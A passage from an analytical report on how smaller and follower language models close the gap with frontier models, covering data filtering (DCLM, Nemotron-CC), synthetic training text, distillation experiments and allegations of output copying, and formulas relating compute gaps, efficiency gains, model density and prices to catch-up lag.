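With 2.6 trillion tokens, including added code and mathematics, the DCLM model reached 63.7 percent. LLaMA-65B had scored almost the same, 63.4 percent, in February 2023. The DCLM model has 6.9 billion parameters and took about 1.1 × 10²³ operations to train, so it needed about a fifth of the compute and a ninth of the parameters. The split used earlier for Phi-3-mini, with 20 tokens per parameter as the best balance, gives:

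9.4 ≈ 2.2 × 4.3

Only the factor of 2.2 comes from needing less compute to reach the score, and better data is the most likely main cause of that reduction. The factor of 4.3 comes from training a small model for longer. Data quality and training length are also linked, because a long training run needs a large supply of good text.

*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2024) addresses the shortage of unique training data. FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline each discard around 90 percent of pages, and about 80 percent of what remains are near-duplicates. That leaves about 0.2 trillion unique tokens in FineWeb-Edu and about 1 trillion in DCLM-Baseline. Training on 15 trillion tokens would repeat the same pages many times, and earlier research had found diminishing returns after four passes.

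Su and colleagues combined three classifiers and gave each page the highest of its three scores, which kept good pages that a single classifier would have missed. They then used a 12-billion-parameter model to rewrite poor pages as clean, encyclopedia-like prose and good pages as summaries, lists of facts, and questions with answers. Unlike Microsoft's textbooks, the rewritten text takes its facts from the source page, so the rewriting model has to supply less information itself.

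Researchers compared the text collections by training 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. Only 73 percent of each model's training text came from the collection under test, and the rest was the same for all models.

| Collection | Tokens (trillions) | Unique real tokens (trillions) | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 | 0.2 | 42.9% | 48.0% | 70.7% | 53.2% |
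| FineWeb-Edu, looser cut-off | 5.4 | 1.1 | 42.4% | 44.7% | 75.4% | 53.2% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 | 1.0 | 53.4% | 47.0% | 76.3% | 57.0% |
| Nemotron-CC | 6.3 | 4.4 | 53.0% | 50.7% | 75.9% | 57.8% |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality part | 1.1 | 0.6 | 59.0% | 52.9% | 76.6% | 60.1% |

NVIDIA had an interest in the outcome, but it also found, as Li, Fang and colleagues had, that DCLM-Baseline beat FineWeb-Edu by a wide margin. The high-quality part of Nemotron-CC beat DCLM-Baseline by 5.6 points on MMLU, about as much as Microsoft gained by nearly doubling the size of Phi-3-mini. The full Nemotron-CC collection only matched DCLM-Baseline on MMLU, but it has more than four times as many unique tokens, so it can support longer training.

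These collections are public, so anyone with enough compute can repeat the experiments. That answers part of the objection about Microsoft's secret data. The experiments confirm that the choice of text has a large effect on exam scores, but they can't show that Microsoft's own textbooks were free of test questions.

### Whether the filters favor exam-like text

A filter can raise exam scores by selecting text that teaches more or text that resembles an exam. All three projects may have raised scores in the second way. FineWeb-Edu selects teaching material, and the DCLM classifier was trained partly on questions with answers. Questions with answers, some of them multiple-choice, make up nearly half of the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC.

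The stricter of FineWeb-Edu's two cut-offs raised ARC-Challenge scores by 3.3 points and MMLU by half a point but lowered HellaSwag by 4.7, and the average over ten tests stayed the same. Penedo and colleagues had chosen the cut-off to balance knowledge and reasoning tests against others such as HellaSwag, so benchmark results influenced what the dataset contained. They also found that models trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted Wikipedia, academic papers and code better than models trained on FineWeb, but predicted general web pages and forum posts less well.

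In NVIDIA's longest run, Su and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, about half of them from Nemotron-CC, and compared it with Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had trained on the same amount. NVIDIA's model led by 5 points on MMLU and 3.1 on ARC-Challenge. But it scored slightly lower on six of the ten tests, and its average was only half a point higher, so a comparison on MMLU alone would greatly overstate the difference between the two models.

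Models may also learn the format of an exam earlier when trained on better text. When Li, Fang and colleagues doubled the training of their 7-billion-parameter models from 140 to 280 billion tokens, the MMLU score rose from 26.3 to 37.3 percent with FineWeb-Edu and from 38.3 to 50.8 percent with DCLM-Baseline. The average over 22 other tasks rose by only 3 to 5 points. This difference suggests that the models were learning how to answer four-option questions as well as facts. If so, part of DCLM-Baseline's lead at this stage comes from learning the format earlier, and the lead would shrink with longer training.

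To test for copied test questions, Li, Fang and colleagues removed MMLU questions from pages that contained the end of the question and at least one of its answer options, then retrained the model. Its score rose from 51.8 to 52.7 percent, so exact copies don't explain the gain. Their search would have missed thoroughly reworded questions.

Other results suggest that the filters do improve models more generally. Using question-and-answer examples to train the DCLM filter, instead of more conventional examples, raised models' average score by 3.5 points on the 22 tasks, which include common sense and language understanding. FineWeb-Edu contains less text on business, finance and law than FineWeb, although MMLU has questions on all three. Text that resembles an exam can also contain the knowledge that the exam is meant to test.

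Conversation is a further check on the DCLM model, because exam practice should help less there. After training to follow instructions, the model won 16.6 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended replies, compared with 17.1 percent for Mistral 7B and 22.9 percent for Llama 3 8B. It was clearly behind Llama 3 8B in conversation, though only 2.5 points behind on MMLU. Meta's private data for teaching models to follow instructions may account for some of that difference.

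The filters thus appear to improve the models, but to raise their exam scores by more than their overall ability. If so, small models would trail the frontier by less time on exams than on practical work, as CAISI's results for larger open-weight models also suggest.

### Mixing synthetic and natural text

Phi-1.5 did well after training almost entirely on synthetic text, but in later experiments such text worked better as a supplement. Kang and colleagues at Meta trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared unfiltered web pages with two kinds of synthetic text, which a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote. One kind rephrased web pages as clean prose or as questions and answers. The other imitated textbooks, on topics taken from randomly chosen web keywords.

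| Training text | Result compared with web pages alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased text only | no faster |
| One-third rephrased, two-thirds web | same loss 5 to 10 times faster, with large amounts of text |
| Textbooks only | notably worse |
| Two-thirds textbooks, one-third web | worse |
| One-third textbooks, two-thirds web | better after about 20 billion tokens |

In a finer search, the best share of clean rephrased text was about 30 percent. For textbooks, the best share was often below 5 percent with small models and little text, and it rose with scale.

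These results do not necessarily contradict those of phi-1.5, because the two studies measured different things. Kang and colleagues measured loss, or how badly a model predicts text, on a broad range of English writing. A model trained only on textbooks predicts other kinds of writing poorly, partly because common words and symbols are missing from its training data. It may still answer exam questions well. Training on FineWeb-Edu similarly raised models' exam scores but made them worse at predicting ordinary web pages.

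Microsoft's textbooks were probably also better, because its researchers chose the topics by hand and revised the data repeatedly to fill gaps, while Kang and colleagues used a weaker model and random keywords. The failure of Kang and colleagues' textbooks is evidence against a simple version of the recipe, but it doesn't show that Microsoft's version fails. The speed-up from rephrasing is also hard to apply to exams. Kang and colleagues compared rephrased text with unfiltered web pages, and a good filter might have provided some of the same benefit.

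The experiments also tested whether synthetic data causes "model collapse", a decline in quality when models learn from other models' output. Rephrased text caused no such decline, while textbook-style text showed some of the predicted pattern. The experiments covered only one generation of models, so they don't show what happens when each generation trains on text written by the previous one.

The advantage of adding synthetic textbooks shrank as models grew, which suggests that synthetic text helps small models more than large ones. If that holds for models above 3 billion parameters, synthetic data would narrow the gap between small models and the frontier.

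For rephrasing existing text into synthetic training data, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model worked better than a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion one gave no further improvement and did worse on clean prose. Developers can therefore make this kind of data without access to a frontier model. This may not be true of textbooks written from a model's own knowledge, because a weak model has less knowledge to draw on.

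*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers varied the prompt, the generating model and the source pages separately, training a new model on 21 billion tokens each time. They used the best combination to produce FinePhrase, a synthetic dataset of 486 billion tokens.

The order of the text matters as well as its wording. In *Beyond Rephrasing*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) generated whole textbooks with a planned table of contents for mid-training, a stage between the main training and the final adjustments. In one test, training on complete books raised the average score by 1.02 points compared with training on the same text as separate sections. Complete books also beat independently rewritten web documents by 1.17 points, which suggests part of a textbook's value lies in its structure. Gains this small could partly reflect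 chance differences between training runs.

Generating synthetic text at scale takes a lot of compute. Su and colleagues used a 12-billion-parameter model to generate nearly 1.9 trillion tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, this took about 4.5 × 10²² operations, nearly as many as training one of their 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens. Processing the source pages took more compute. A developer that generates its own data has to include this compute in the total needed to catch up, but NVIDIA published its collection, so others can reuse the text without generating it again.

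## Distillation experiments

A small model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning can score higher on exams than one trained on its own attempts, and the training takes far less compute. This helps explain why a company's small models follow its large ones so quickly. It is harder to measure how much distillation shortens the lag between rival companies, and no clean estimate exists.

### Forms of distillation and the access they need

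Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave distillation its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They pointed out that the probabilities a trained model assigns to wrong answers contain information that the correct label alone does not. For example, an image classifier that recognises a BMW also gives "garbage truck" a small probability and "carrot" a far smaller one, which reflects what it has learned about how objects resemble each other.

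A language model does something similar with tokens. It calculates a number z for every token that could come next and converts these numbers into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that is normally 1. Suppose the numbers for the answer letters A to D are 6, 4, 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 86, 12, 2 and 0.2 percent. At a temperature of 2, they are about 64, 24, 9 and 3 percent, so the unlikely options have more influence on training.

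The student learns by minimising a loss with two parts:

loss = (1 − w) × T² × (−Σ_i p_i log q_i) + w × (−log q_correct)

Here p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, both at the raised temperature. The first part is smallest when the two match. The second part is small when the student gives the correct answer a high probability at a temperature of 1. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a low weight w on the second part. Raising the temperature weakens the first part's effect on training by a factor of about T², and multiplying by T² restores it.

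In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made only 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected one number that made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave for images of other digits.

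Matching probabilities requires the teacher's weights or a service that reveals the probabilities, which closed developers don't usually offer. A company without that access can collect the teacher's written answers and train the student to predict them, like any other text. The student learns only which token the teacher chose at each step, so each token carries less information. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that this isn't distillation in the original sense, but people still call it distillation.

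The teacher can also grade answers that the student writes. This gives the student practice in continuing from its own mistakes, as it must in an exam, which training on the teacher's text does not provide.

| What the teacher supplies | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Probabilities for every token of a text | weights, or a service that reveals the probabilities |
| Written answers | answers only |
| Probabilities for every token of the student's own answer | weights, or a service that reveals the probabilities |
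| A written grade for the student's own answer | answers only |

### Copying ChatGPT's answers in 2023

By early 2023, several groups had fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and claimed that the models nearly matched it. Vicuna's developers, for example, put its quality at 90 percent of ChatGPT's. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by building their own imitations.

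"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, mostly ones people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model had written which. They rated roughly 70 percent of the best fine-tuned model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

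The imitation models scored no higher than before the training, and sometimes lower, on MMLU, the HumanEval coding problems and Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about Wikipedia topics. Training on more conversations made little difference, but scores rose steadily with the size of the base model.

The crowd workers had responded mostly to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did the same 13 percent of the time before the training and 81 percent after it. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list 83 percent of the time. The imitation model's answers sounded as confident as ChatGPT's, and people without expertise could easily miss the factual errors.

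Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions and trained separate models on them.

| Model | Natural Questions score before | After broad conversations | After similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17% | 10% | 22% |
| LLaMA 13B | 20% | 15% | 27% |

ChatGPT scored 31 percent, so the larger model closed 7 of the 11 points between it and ChatGPT. Some of that gain may come from format, because the test accepted only exact matches and ChatGPT had instructions to keep its answers to a few words. Training on long conversations would have had the opposite effect.

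Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly helps a model use what it learned in its main training and adds little knowledge. Open developers therefore needed better base models more than ChatGPT's answers.

### DeepSeek R1's small versions

DeepSeek released six smaller models alongside R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company made them by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with R1, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. DeepSeek describes training only on samples, although Epoch AI writes that the small models learned from R1's probabilities. The difference matters because anyone who can obtain a model's full reasoning can train on samples.

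The table includes two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH-500 and the much harder AIME. The last column gives each model's margin over the 25 percent expected from guessing on GPQA Diamond, as a share of R1's margin.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Share of R1's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% | 19% |
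| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% | 52% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8 | 89.1% | 50.4% | 49.0% | 52% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 | 93.9% | 69.7% | 59.1% | 73% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% | 80% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70 | 94.5% | 70.0% | 65.2% | 86% |
| R1 (teacher) | 671 | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% | 100% |

The 7-billion-parameter version came within a point of GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond eight months after GPT-4o's release. The 70-billion version matched the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet three months after that version's release. GPQA Diamond scores fall steeply below 14 billion parameters. The smallest model scored not far above guessing but still solved 84 percent of MATH-500, so an easy test can miss most of what a student model failed to learn.

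DeepSeek also tested how far a small model could get without a teacher by training Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, coding and science problems. The table includes Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier reasoning model of the same size.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
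| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0% | 54.5% | 41.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

On GPQA Diamond, the distilled model led by 7 points, or 14 questions. The best scores were then rising by about 2.3 points a month, so 7 points equaled about three months of frontier progress. An ordinary Qwen2.5-32B had scored 47 percent in Epoch AI's data, so the whole gain from distillation was 15 points, or six to seven months of progress. Because the test is so short, either estimate could easily be off by two months.

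*DeepSeek-R1* concludes that reinforcement learning on a small model takes enormous compute and may still not match distillation. QwQ-32B, which Alibaba released in March 2025, weakened the second part of that conclusion. Alibaba credited the model's results to large-scale reinforcement learning. It scored 65.6 percent on GPQA Diamond, according to Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Less than two months earlier, the distilled model of the same size had scored 62.1 percent.

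Newer base models may have learned from other models' reasoning even without deliberate distillation, because so much of it is now online. DeepSeek therefore repeated its experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before the first reasoning model, o1-preview. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's instruction-trained version. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model, built on a newer base, scored 55.5 percent.

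### Fewer examples and less compute

Useful training sets can be much smaller than DeepSeek's. *s1* (2025) describes cutting 59,000 reasoning samples to 1,000 and testing how their number, variety and difficulty affect the result. R1's samples averaged about 5,000 tokens, by Epoch AI's reading of the paper. At that length, 1,000 samples contain about 5 million tokens, far too little text to teach a model much science. Any large gain in exam scores must therefore come mainly from better use of what the model has already learned.

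Alibaba used distillation for the smaller models in its Qwen3 series, which range from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. In the first phase, each small model learned from larger models' answers, some with long reasoning and some without. In the second, it wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities for each token towards those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.

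According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, distillation needed about a tenth of the GPU hours of the four-stage training that Alibaba used for its largest models. In one comparison, distillation took 1,800 GPU hours and reinforcement learning took 17,920. The students also came close to their teachers on GPQA Diamond, where Qwen3-14B scored 64.0 percent and Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 65.8, while the two teachers scored 68.4 and 71.1.

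Alibaba presents the small models' results as proof that the method works, but some of the progress came from pretraining. The base version of Qwen3-8B scored 44 percent on GPQA, up from 36 percent for the base version of its predecessor, Qwen2.5-7B.

Alibaba used the same two phases for the small models in a later series that also handles images, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). That series includes the 4-billion-parameter general model that outscored Google's medical model of the same size on MedQA, so distillation may have contributed to that result too.

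These savings leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied how best to divide a compute budget between teacher and student. If a teacher already exists, or if one teacher will serve many students, distillation beats ordinary training until compute reaches a threshold that grows with the size of the student. If a developer has no teacher and wants only one student, training the student directly is better.

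Distillation suited DeepSeek and Alibaba because they had built their large models anyway and distilled each into several small ones. A company that distills a rival's model benefits even more, because the rival has paid to train the teacher. However, Busbridge and colleagues studied distillation as an alternative to a model's main training, so their results apply only loosely to brief fine-tuning on a teacher's reasoning.

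### Why copying worked better in 2025 than in 2023

DeepSeek used far more teacher text than Gudibande and colleagues, about 4 billion tokens compared with at most 150 million, but its base models were also trained on far more text. Alibaba reported 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5, while Meta trained the two smaller LLaMA models on about 1 trillion. The teacher text amounted to about 1/4,500 of the base models' training text for DeepSeek in 2025 and 1/6,700 for Gudibande and colleagues in 2023, a small difference given how much the results differed.

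The content of the training text had changed more. ChatGPT's conversational answers mostly gave conclusions, whereas R1's samples include failed attempts, checks and corrections. A student model trained on them learns to work through problems at length, which takes more computation during the exam. On mathematics competition problems from 2024, R1 averaged 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem, while GPT-4o's answers averaged 711. Part of a distilled model's higher score comes from this extra computation.

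The base models were also much stronger. Learning to check its steps can help a model that already knows the relevant chemistry, but a weaker model learns the style of a careful answer without the facts to support it. DeepSeek saw a similar dependence on the base model in its early reinforcement-learning trials. Its models with 7 and 16 billion parameters became repetitive as their answers grew longer, and their mathematics scores did not improve meaningfully.

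The choice of tests also affected the results. Longer, careful reasoning can help a model solve mathematics problems and many GPQA questions, but it can't supply the facts a model must remember to answer Natural Questions. Even in 2023, imitation raised scores when the training examples resembled the test.

The two sets of results are compatible because training on a teacher's answers can quickly improve an ability that the base model almost has, but it adds little general knowledge. Vitabile and colleagues' medical experiments fit this explanation, since changing the teacher affected conversation scores far more than exam averages.

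### Allegations of copying between companies

Developers of closed models usually forbid customers from training competing models on their outputs. By July 2026, nearly all major American developers had published reports of Chinese companies doing this, according to *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (Chan, 2026). Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using Claude's outputs. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic alleged that MiniMax alone had made at least 10 million exchanges with Claude.

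Epoch AI estimated that these exchanges could contain 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as the R1 samples. That estimate assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, as the language-model researcher Nathan Lambert suggested. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, the total would be 10 billion. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't easily check its count. Even an accurate count would measure only how much text MiniMax collected, not how much its models improved.

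Similarities in wording are another kind of evidence. Analysts can compare the words and phrases that one model uses unusually often with those that other models overuse. Epoch AI reports that such comparisons could mean DeepSeek switched its source of synthetic text from OpenAI's models to Google's Gemini, but it is unsure how much weight to give them. The 2023 imitation study is a reason for caution because its models took on ChatGPT's style without gaining its abilities.

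Lambert and Brand give the most detailed reply to the allegations in *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast. They accept that Chinese companies train on the outputs of closed models, and that some get around access restrictions to obtain the reasoning as well as the final answers. But they argue that this text helps mainly in early fine-tuning, while a model's strongest abilities now come from reinforcement learning, where copying is harder.

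Lambert and Brand note that a large reinforcement-learning run involves tens of millions of attempts, and that paying a frontier model to grade them all would be slow and extremely expensive. The scale of the MiniMax allegation is consistent with this, since ten million exchanges would be plenty for fine-tuning but would cover only a quarter to a half of the 20 to 40 million attempts they cite for one recent run. A company could still have a frontier model grade a sample of the attempts, or use its grades to train a cheaper grader.

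Lambert and Brand also point out that the strongest model isn't always the best teacher. One of the best open collections of reasoning text comes from QwQ-32B, and researchers who tried to improve on it with newer, stronger teachers have largely failed. Lambert and Brand add that if distillation were enough, any company could catch up with the best Chinese models by training on their outputs. This is a good argument that distillation isn't enough, but distillation could still save a lot of time for a company that also has a strong base model and can run reinforcement learning.

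Both men work with open models and oppose restrictions on distillation, so they have reasons to play down its importance. But they also criticised the technology analyst Ben Thompson, an ally who wants distillation allowed, for claiming that it matters more as reinforcement learning grows because frontier models can do the grading. According to Willison (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, Thompson proposes a law against terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies, because he considers it nearly impossible to stop.

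Chan wants the American government to help developers coordinate against copying, but doubts that distillation alone explains the Chinese companies' success. He argues that Kimi K3 came too close to the best American models for copying to be the only cause, and also credits talent and investment. That closeness is weak evidence by itself, because a company that copied very effectively would also stay just behind the models it copied.

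### Whether a tenth of the compute is enough

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the developer of the GLM models) combined. Epoch AI considered three ways the smaller companies could keep up: inventing better methods, copying published or leaked methods, and training on frontier models' outputs. Each helps close the gap only if it benefits the smaller companies more than the leaders.

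It found little reason to expect such an advantage in inventing methods. Testing new ideas takes a lot of compute, and the leading companies can pay researchers more. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs.

The leaders can also copy methods from companies that publish papers. Copying takes time, however. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months, but its version was less accurate. Even a company that learned a rival's methods on the day of a release might need three months for a new training run, while the leaders kept improving.

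Training on frontier outputs looked more promising, and Epoch AI tentatively concluded that it could reduce compute several-fold. Results from student models trained on R1's outputs suggest a several-fold reduction on GPQA Diamond and a more than hundredfold reduction on MATH. These figures differ so much that neither is a good guide to general ability. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training.

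Epoch AI treats OpenAI's GPT-5 mini as a distilled version of GPT-5 and reports that voters preferred the larger model about 56 percent of the time. Under the rating formula used earlier for LM Arena, that is a gap of about 42 points, or about six months of frontier progress at 80 points a year. Such mini models often do considerably worse on tests of factual recall.

Overall, Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it. It expects distillation to help less if developers keep their best models from the public, and notes that companies would still have to build their own reinforcement learning environments.

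A rough calculation from the lag gives a similar figure. Earlier comparisons on MMLU suggested that the compute needed for a given score halves every five to eight months. Over a six-month lag, that general progress would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.7 to 2.3. A company with a tenth of the frontier's compute would have to make up the remaining factor of four to six in some other way.

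Distillation could account for some or all of that factor, but so could copied methods, less experimentation, or a narrower focus on the abilities that exams measure. The calculation therefore can't isolate the effect of distillation. It also rests on halving times from just two pairs of models, and those times may already include some benefit from text written by other models.

Lambert and Brand suggest, without measuring it, that training on a frontier model's answers can gain a company a few months in a specific field. A proper estimate would require training one copy of a base model on a closed frontier model's answers and another copy on an older open model's answers, then giving both the same reinforcement learning. They doubt that anyone will publish such a comparison, because the company would have to reveal how it obtained the closed model's answers.

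## Statistical models of size, compute and time

How long a follower takes to catch up depends mainly on how much less compute it has than the leader and how fast the compute needed for a given score falls. Published estimates suggest a lag of 5 to 10 months for a company with a tenth of the leader's compute. Open-weight models have trailed the frontier by 6 to 7 months on the ECI. Small models are also limited by how many facts their parameters can store.

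### From a compute gap to a lag

Suppose that each year training compute grows by a factor c, and that better methods make each unit of compute go further by a factor a. "Effective compute" is the product of the two, so it grows by c × a a year. If the follower has a fraction f of the leader's compute and both improve at these rates, the follower reaches the leader's present level after L years, when

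f × (c × a)^L = 1

Solving for L gives the lag:

L = ln(1/f) / ln(c × a)

Given Anthropic's roughly tenfold lead in compute spending over MiniMax and Zhipu AI, f = 0.1 is a reasonable example. Epoch AI has estimated that frontier training compute grows by 4 to 5 times a year. With c = 5 and a = 3:

L = ln 10 / ln 15 = 2.30 / 2.71 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months

With a = 6, the lag is ln 10 / ln 30, or about 8 months. Doubling the rate of efficiency gains shortens the lag by only two months, because growth in compute already accounts for much of the catch-up.

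The formula assumes that a model's score depends only on effective compute, and that both growth rates are steady and the same for leader and follower. It also assumes that the follower has the leader's methods as soon as the leader does. If the follower learns of them d years late, the lag becomes

L = (ln(1/f) + d × ln a) / ln(c × a)

With a = 3, a six-month delay adds about 2.4 months to the lag. Distillation shortens the lag because it gives the follower a source of efficiency that the leader lacks.

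A follower whose compute doesn't grow can reach today's frontier only through efficiency gains, so c drops out of the formula and the lag becomes ln(1/f) / ln a. For a tenfold gap, that is 25 months with a = 3 and 15 months with a = 6. The lag increases over time because the leader's compute keeps growing. With c = 5 and a = 3, the lag behind the frontier a year from now is about 18 months longer than the lag behind today's. A university group with a fixed cluster therefore falls further behind, even if it adopts every new method immediately.

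### How fast the compute requirement falls

Estimates of a range from 3 to 60, mainly because they measure different things.

The lowest estimate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. Using results from 2012 to 2023, they found that the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting standard collections of text fell by a factor of about 3 each year. The estimate covers only pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out later training on instructions and reasoning, which has raised exam scores a great deal since 2023.

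*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, puts the figure at about 6, with a range of 1 to 50. It describes a model's capability as

capability = k × log(compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of the methods. To turn a rise in b into a saving in compute, one has to know k, the amount of capability that extra compute buys. Suppose that models trained with the same compute gain 8 points in a year. If ten times the compute is worth 10 points, the gain equals a 6-fold saving in compute. If it is worth only 5 points, the same gain equals a 40-fold saving. The paper estimates k from just 12 Llama models, which explains much of the wide range.

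A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, directly measured how fast the training compute needed to match earlier models falls. For each level of the Artificial Analysis index, he tracked the smallest amount of training compute that had reached it so far and fitted a line to the decline from 2023 to 2025. The median decline across levels was 16-fold a year, and the average weighted by his confidence in each level was nearly 60-fold.

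When the researcher used only the most reliable compute estimates, the annual factor ranged from 1.2 at one level to more than 19,000 at another. Progress can also look too fast if the first model to reach a level used compute inefficiently. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less estimated compute, but this did not reflect a tenfold improvement in methods during that week. Leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B lowered the weighted average to 44 but left the median at 16. The researcher's own overall estimate was 20, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200.

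Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, used roughly a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. That rate is equivalent to about a 40-fold saving per year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, so it makes up for some of the reduction in training compute by using more compute on every question.

The table shows the lag that each estimate implies for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute.

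| Efficiency gain per year | What it measures | Lag if compute grows fivefold a year | Lag if the follower's compute is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | predicting text | 10 months | 25 months |
| 6 | capability at a given compute | 8 months | 15 months |
| 16 | catching up, median | 6 months | 10 months |
| 60 | catching up, weighted average | 5 months | 7 months |

The catch-up figures are the right kind of estimate for a lag because they measure how quickly the compute needed to match an already reached score falls. They include the benefit of distillation and of synthetic text from stronger models, but also apparent gains that don't reflect a real reduction in compute, such as those from tuning to public benchmarks and longer reasoning at answer time. From PaLM or Chinchilla to Phi-3-mini, compute fell by a factor of only 3 to 5 a year, but none of those models reasons at length.

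We can't tell from the observed lag which estimate is right. With a tenfold compute gap, a lag of 6 to 7 months implies an efficiency gain of 10 to 20 times a year. But the tenfold figure compares companies' total spending, much of which goes to serving customers and running experiments. If the followers' best training runs used 30 percent as much compute as the leaders', a gain of only about 2 times a year would produce the same lag.

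### Parameters and prices

The "densing law", which Chaojun Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University proposed in 2024, describes the fall in model size instead of compute. They trained a series of small reference models and used them to estimate how many parameters a reference model would need to match a given model's test scores. Dividing that number by the model's actual parameter count gives its density:

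density = parameters a reference model would need / actual parameters

A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Xiao and colleagues found that the highest density among open models doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, a model with a tenth of the parameters matches the same score about 11 months later.

The densing law's rate is faster than the two lowest estimates of the fall in compute, partly because the law's reference models represent a fixed amount of training text, so a developer can raise a model's density just by training it on more. The measured rate also depends on the starting model. The size needed to score about 68 percent on MMLU halved every 3.4 months from PaLM to Phi-3-mini, almost exactly the densing law's rate, but only every 6 months from Chinchilla to Phi-3-mini.

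Prices are a third measure, and the one that matters most to users. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run whole benchmarks between April 2024 and late 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer, then fitted

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

where logit(score) is the logarithm of score / (1 − score). The coefficient β₂ gives the fall in price for a fixed score. Among models that offered the best score for their price, it came to 5 to 10 times a year on GPQA Diamond and on competition mathematics. At those rates, a given result costs a tenth as much after 12 to 17 months.

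Prices for GPT-3.5-level models fell about twice as fast or more in Stanford HAI's series, by a factor of 19 a year. The series measures price per token, so it doesn't account for the extra tokens that newer models use for reasoning. It also starts in 2022, when prices may have been falling unusually quickly.

The decline in price also depends on the score. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and by only 1.7 for the lowest. To isolate the effect of better methods from those of competition and cheaper chips, they looked only at open-weight models, which any provider can serve and which should therefore carry little markup. After they divided by the fall in hardware prices, the remaining decline was about a factor of 3 a year. That matches Ho and colleagues' figure for pretraining, but the agreement may be a coincidence,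 since one figure concerns running a model and the other training it.

The cost of matching an older benchmark result falls quickly, but the cost of running a benchmark on a typical new model has stayed flat or risen, because newer models are larger and reason for longer.

### What a 13-billion-parameter model can score

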